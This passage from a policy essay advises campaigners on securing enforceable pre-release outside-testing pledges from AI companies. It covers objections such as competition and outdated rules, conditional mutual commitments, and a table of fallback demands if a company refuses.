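Experience in other industries suggests that many companies will accept an enforceable demand, though some will refuse. Walmart and Gap rejected the Bangladesh Accord, which let unions take brands to arbitration, and set up their own programme without a similar right. More than 200 other brands signed. But the brands were under intense pressure after a disaster, and they risked much less than an AI company that lets an outside laboratory delay its most valuable product. Campaigners are therefore more likely to succeed by asking for one or two precise promises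 than by demanding that a company rewrite its whole framework. If the company refuses, they can at least report exactly what it would not promise.

A company might also keep to the letter of a pledge while defeating its purpose. It could hire a friendly laboratory, or design safeguards that stop the attacks in one test and little else. Drafters can reduce this risk by letting the laboratory change its test without warning the company, and by requiring the laboratory to publish its methods in enough detail for other experts to criticise them. They can also state the pledge's purpose, which would help a court choose between two plausible readings. These measures won't eliminate the problem, but vague wording would make it worse, because a company that would cheat on a specific test could more easily claim that its safeguards are "appropriate".

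Fixed rules can also become outdated. *Trust but Verify* warns that policymakers who respond too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave society exposed. A pledge to run a particular test in 2027 could be useless by 2029, or keep experts from studying a new danger.

This is a good argument against fixing the technical details permanently, but a much weaker one against fixing who does the testing, when they do it and what the company must publish. The company could promise to use the latest version of Laboratory X's test, so the standard could change without an amendment. It could also limit the whole pledge to two years. Courts find it easier to enforce a promise with a definite end date, as the *Asmus* case showed, and the company would not have to guess what testing will look like in ten years.

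The hardest objection is that unilateral limits favour careless rivals. Anthropic raised this objection when it withdrew its commitment to pause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly describes how competition erodes voluntary commitments, because when one laboratory weakens its standards, others have a commercial reason to follow.

The strength of this objection depends on what the company has to give up. A company that promises to stop developing a model indefinitely could lose the lead, but it gives up almost nothing by promising to publish a quarterly list. Testing for 20 working days would delay a release by about a month at most, or less if the laboratory started before the company had finished preparing the release. The objection therefore applies much more to pauses than to the kind of testing in Draft 4.

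Companies could make more demanding promises conditional on each other's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests this for AI chips that could enforce rules on their own users. Each party would commit for a fixed period if the others did the same, and would renew before the commitment expired, so the others would have some warning if one party failed to renew.

Companies could use the same structure in a written pledge. Company A might promise not to train a model above a certain capability level until the end of 2028 if four named competitors published the same promise. Each company would have to announce by June 30, 2028 whether it would renew. Unlike Google DeepMind's broad clause on what other organisations do, this condition depends on published promises from named companies, so anyone could check whether it had been met. But without special chips, a company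 could break its promise secretly. Agreements between competitors to delay products can also raise problems under competition law, so the companies would need legal advice or government support.

### What to ask for if a company refuses

Few companies will accept Draft 4 in full, so the table gives a suggested order for giving up the draft's terms, starting with the ones companies are likely to resist most.

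| If the company refuses... | Ask instead for... | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with an outside party | The same terms in its SB 53 framework | Anyone other than the attorney general being able to enforce the promise |
| Outside consent to changes | 90 days' notice, with a list of changes and reasons | The ability to block a change |
| A minimum test score | A score that the company chooses and publishes before testing | Any assurance that the score is high enough |
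| A place in the SB 53 framework | A statement in each system card on whether the company followed its voluntary policy | The penalty for breaking the promise itself |
| No release until the laboratory has finished | Publication of the laboratory's report within 30 days of release | The chance to find a danger before the public can use the model |
| Outside testing of every model | A quarterly list showing which models outsiders tested and which they did not | Any duty to have the models tested |

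The order of priority should change with the circumstances. If a company is about to release a model that its own staff consider dangerous, testing before release matters more than the consent term, and a campaigner should be willing to give up almost everything else to get it. If the company already uses a good laboratory, stopping the company from abandoning the practice is more useful.

Campaigners should give up the quarterly list last because it takes the company little effort and is useful to almost everyone else. Customers could use it to choose a supplier, and legislators could see whether voluntary testing was working. A false entry would also give an attorney general a clear statement to challenge.

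A company might offer only to "work towards" testing every model by 2028, or to set up a committee to consider the idea. A campaigner who announces this as a victory helps the company take credit for a promise it hasn't made. The campaigner would do better to accept the quarterly list for 2027, even if the first edition shows that outsiders tested none of the company's models.
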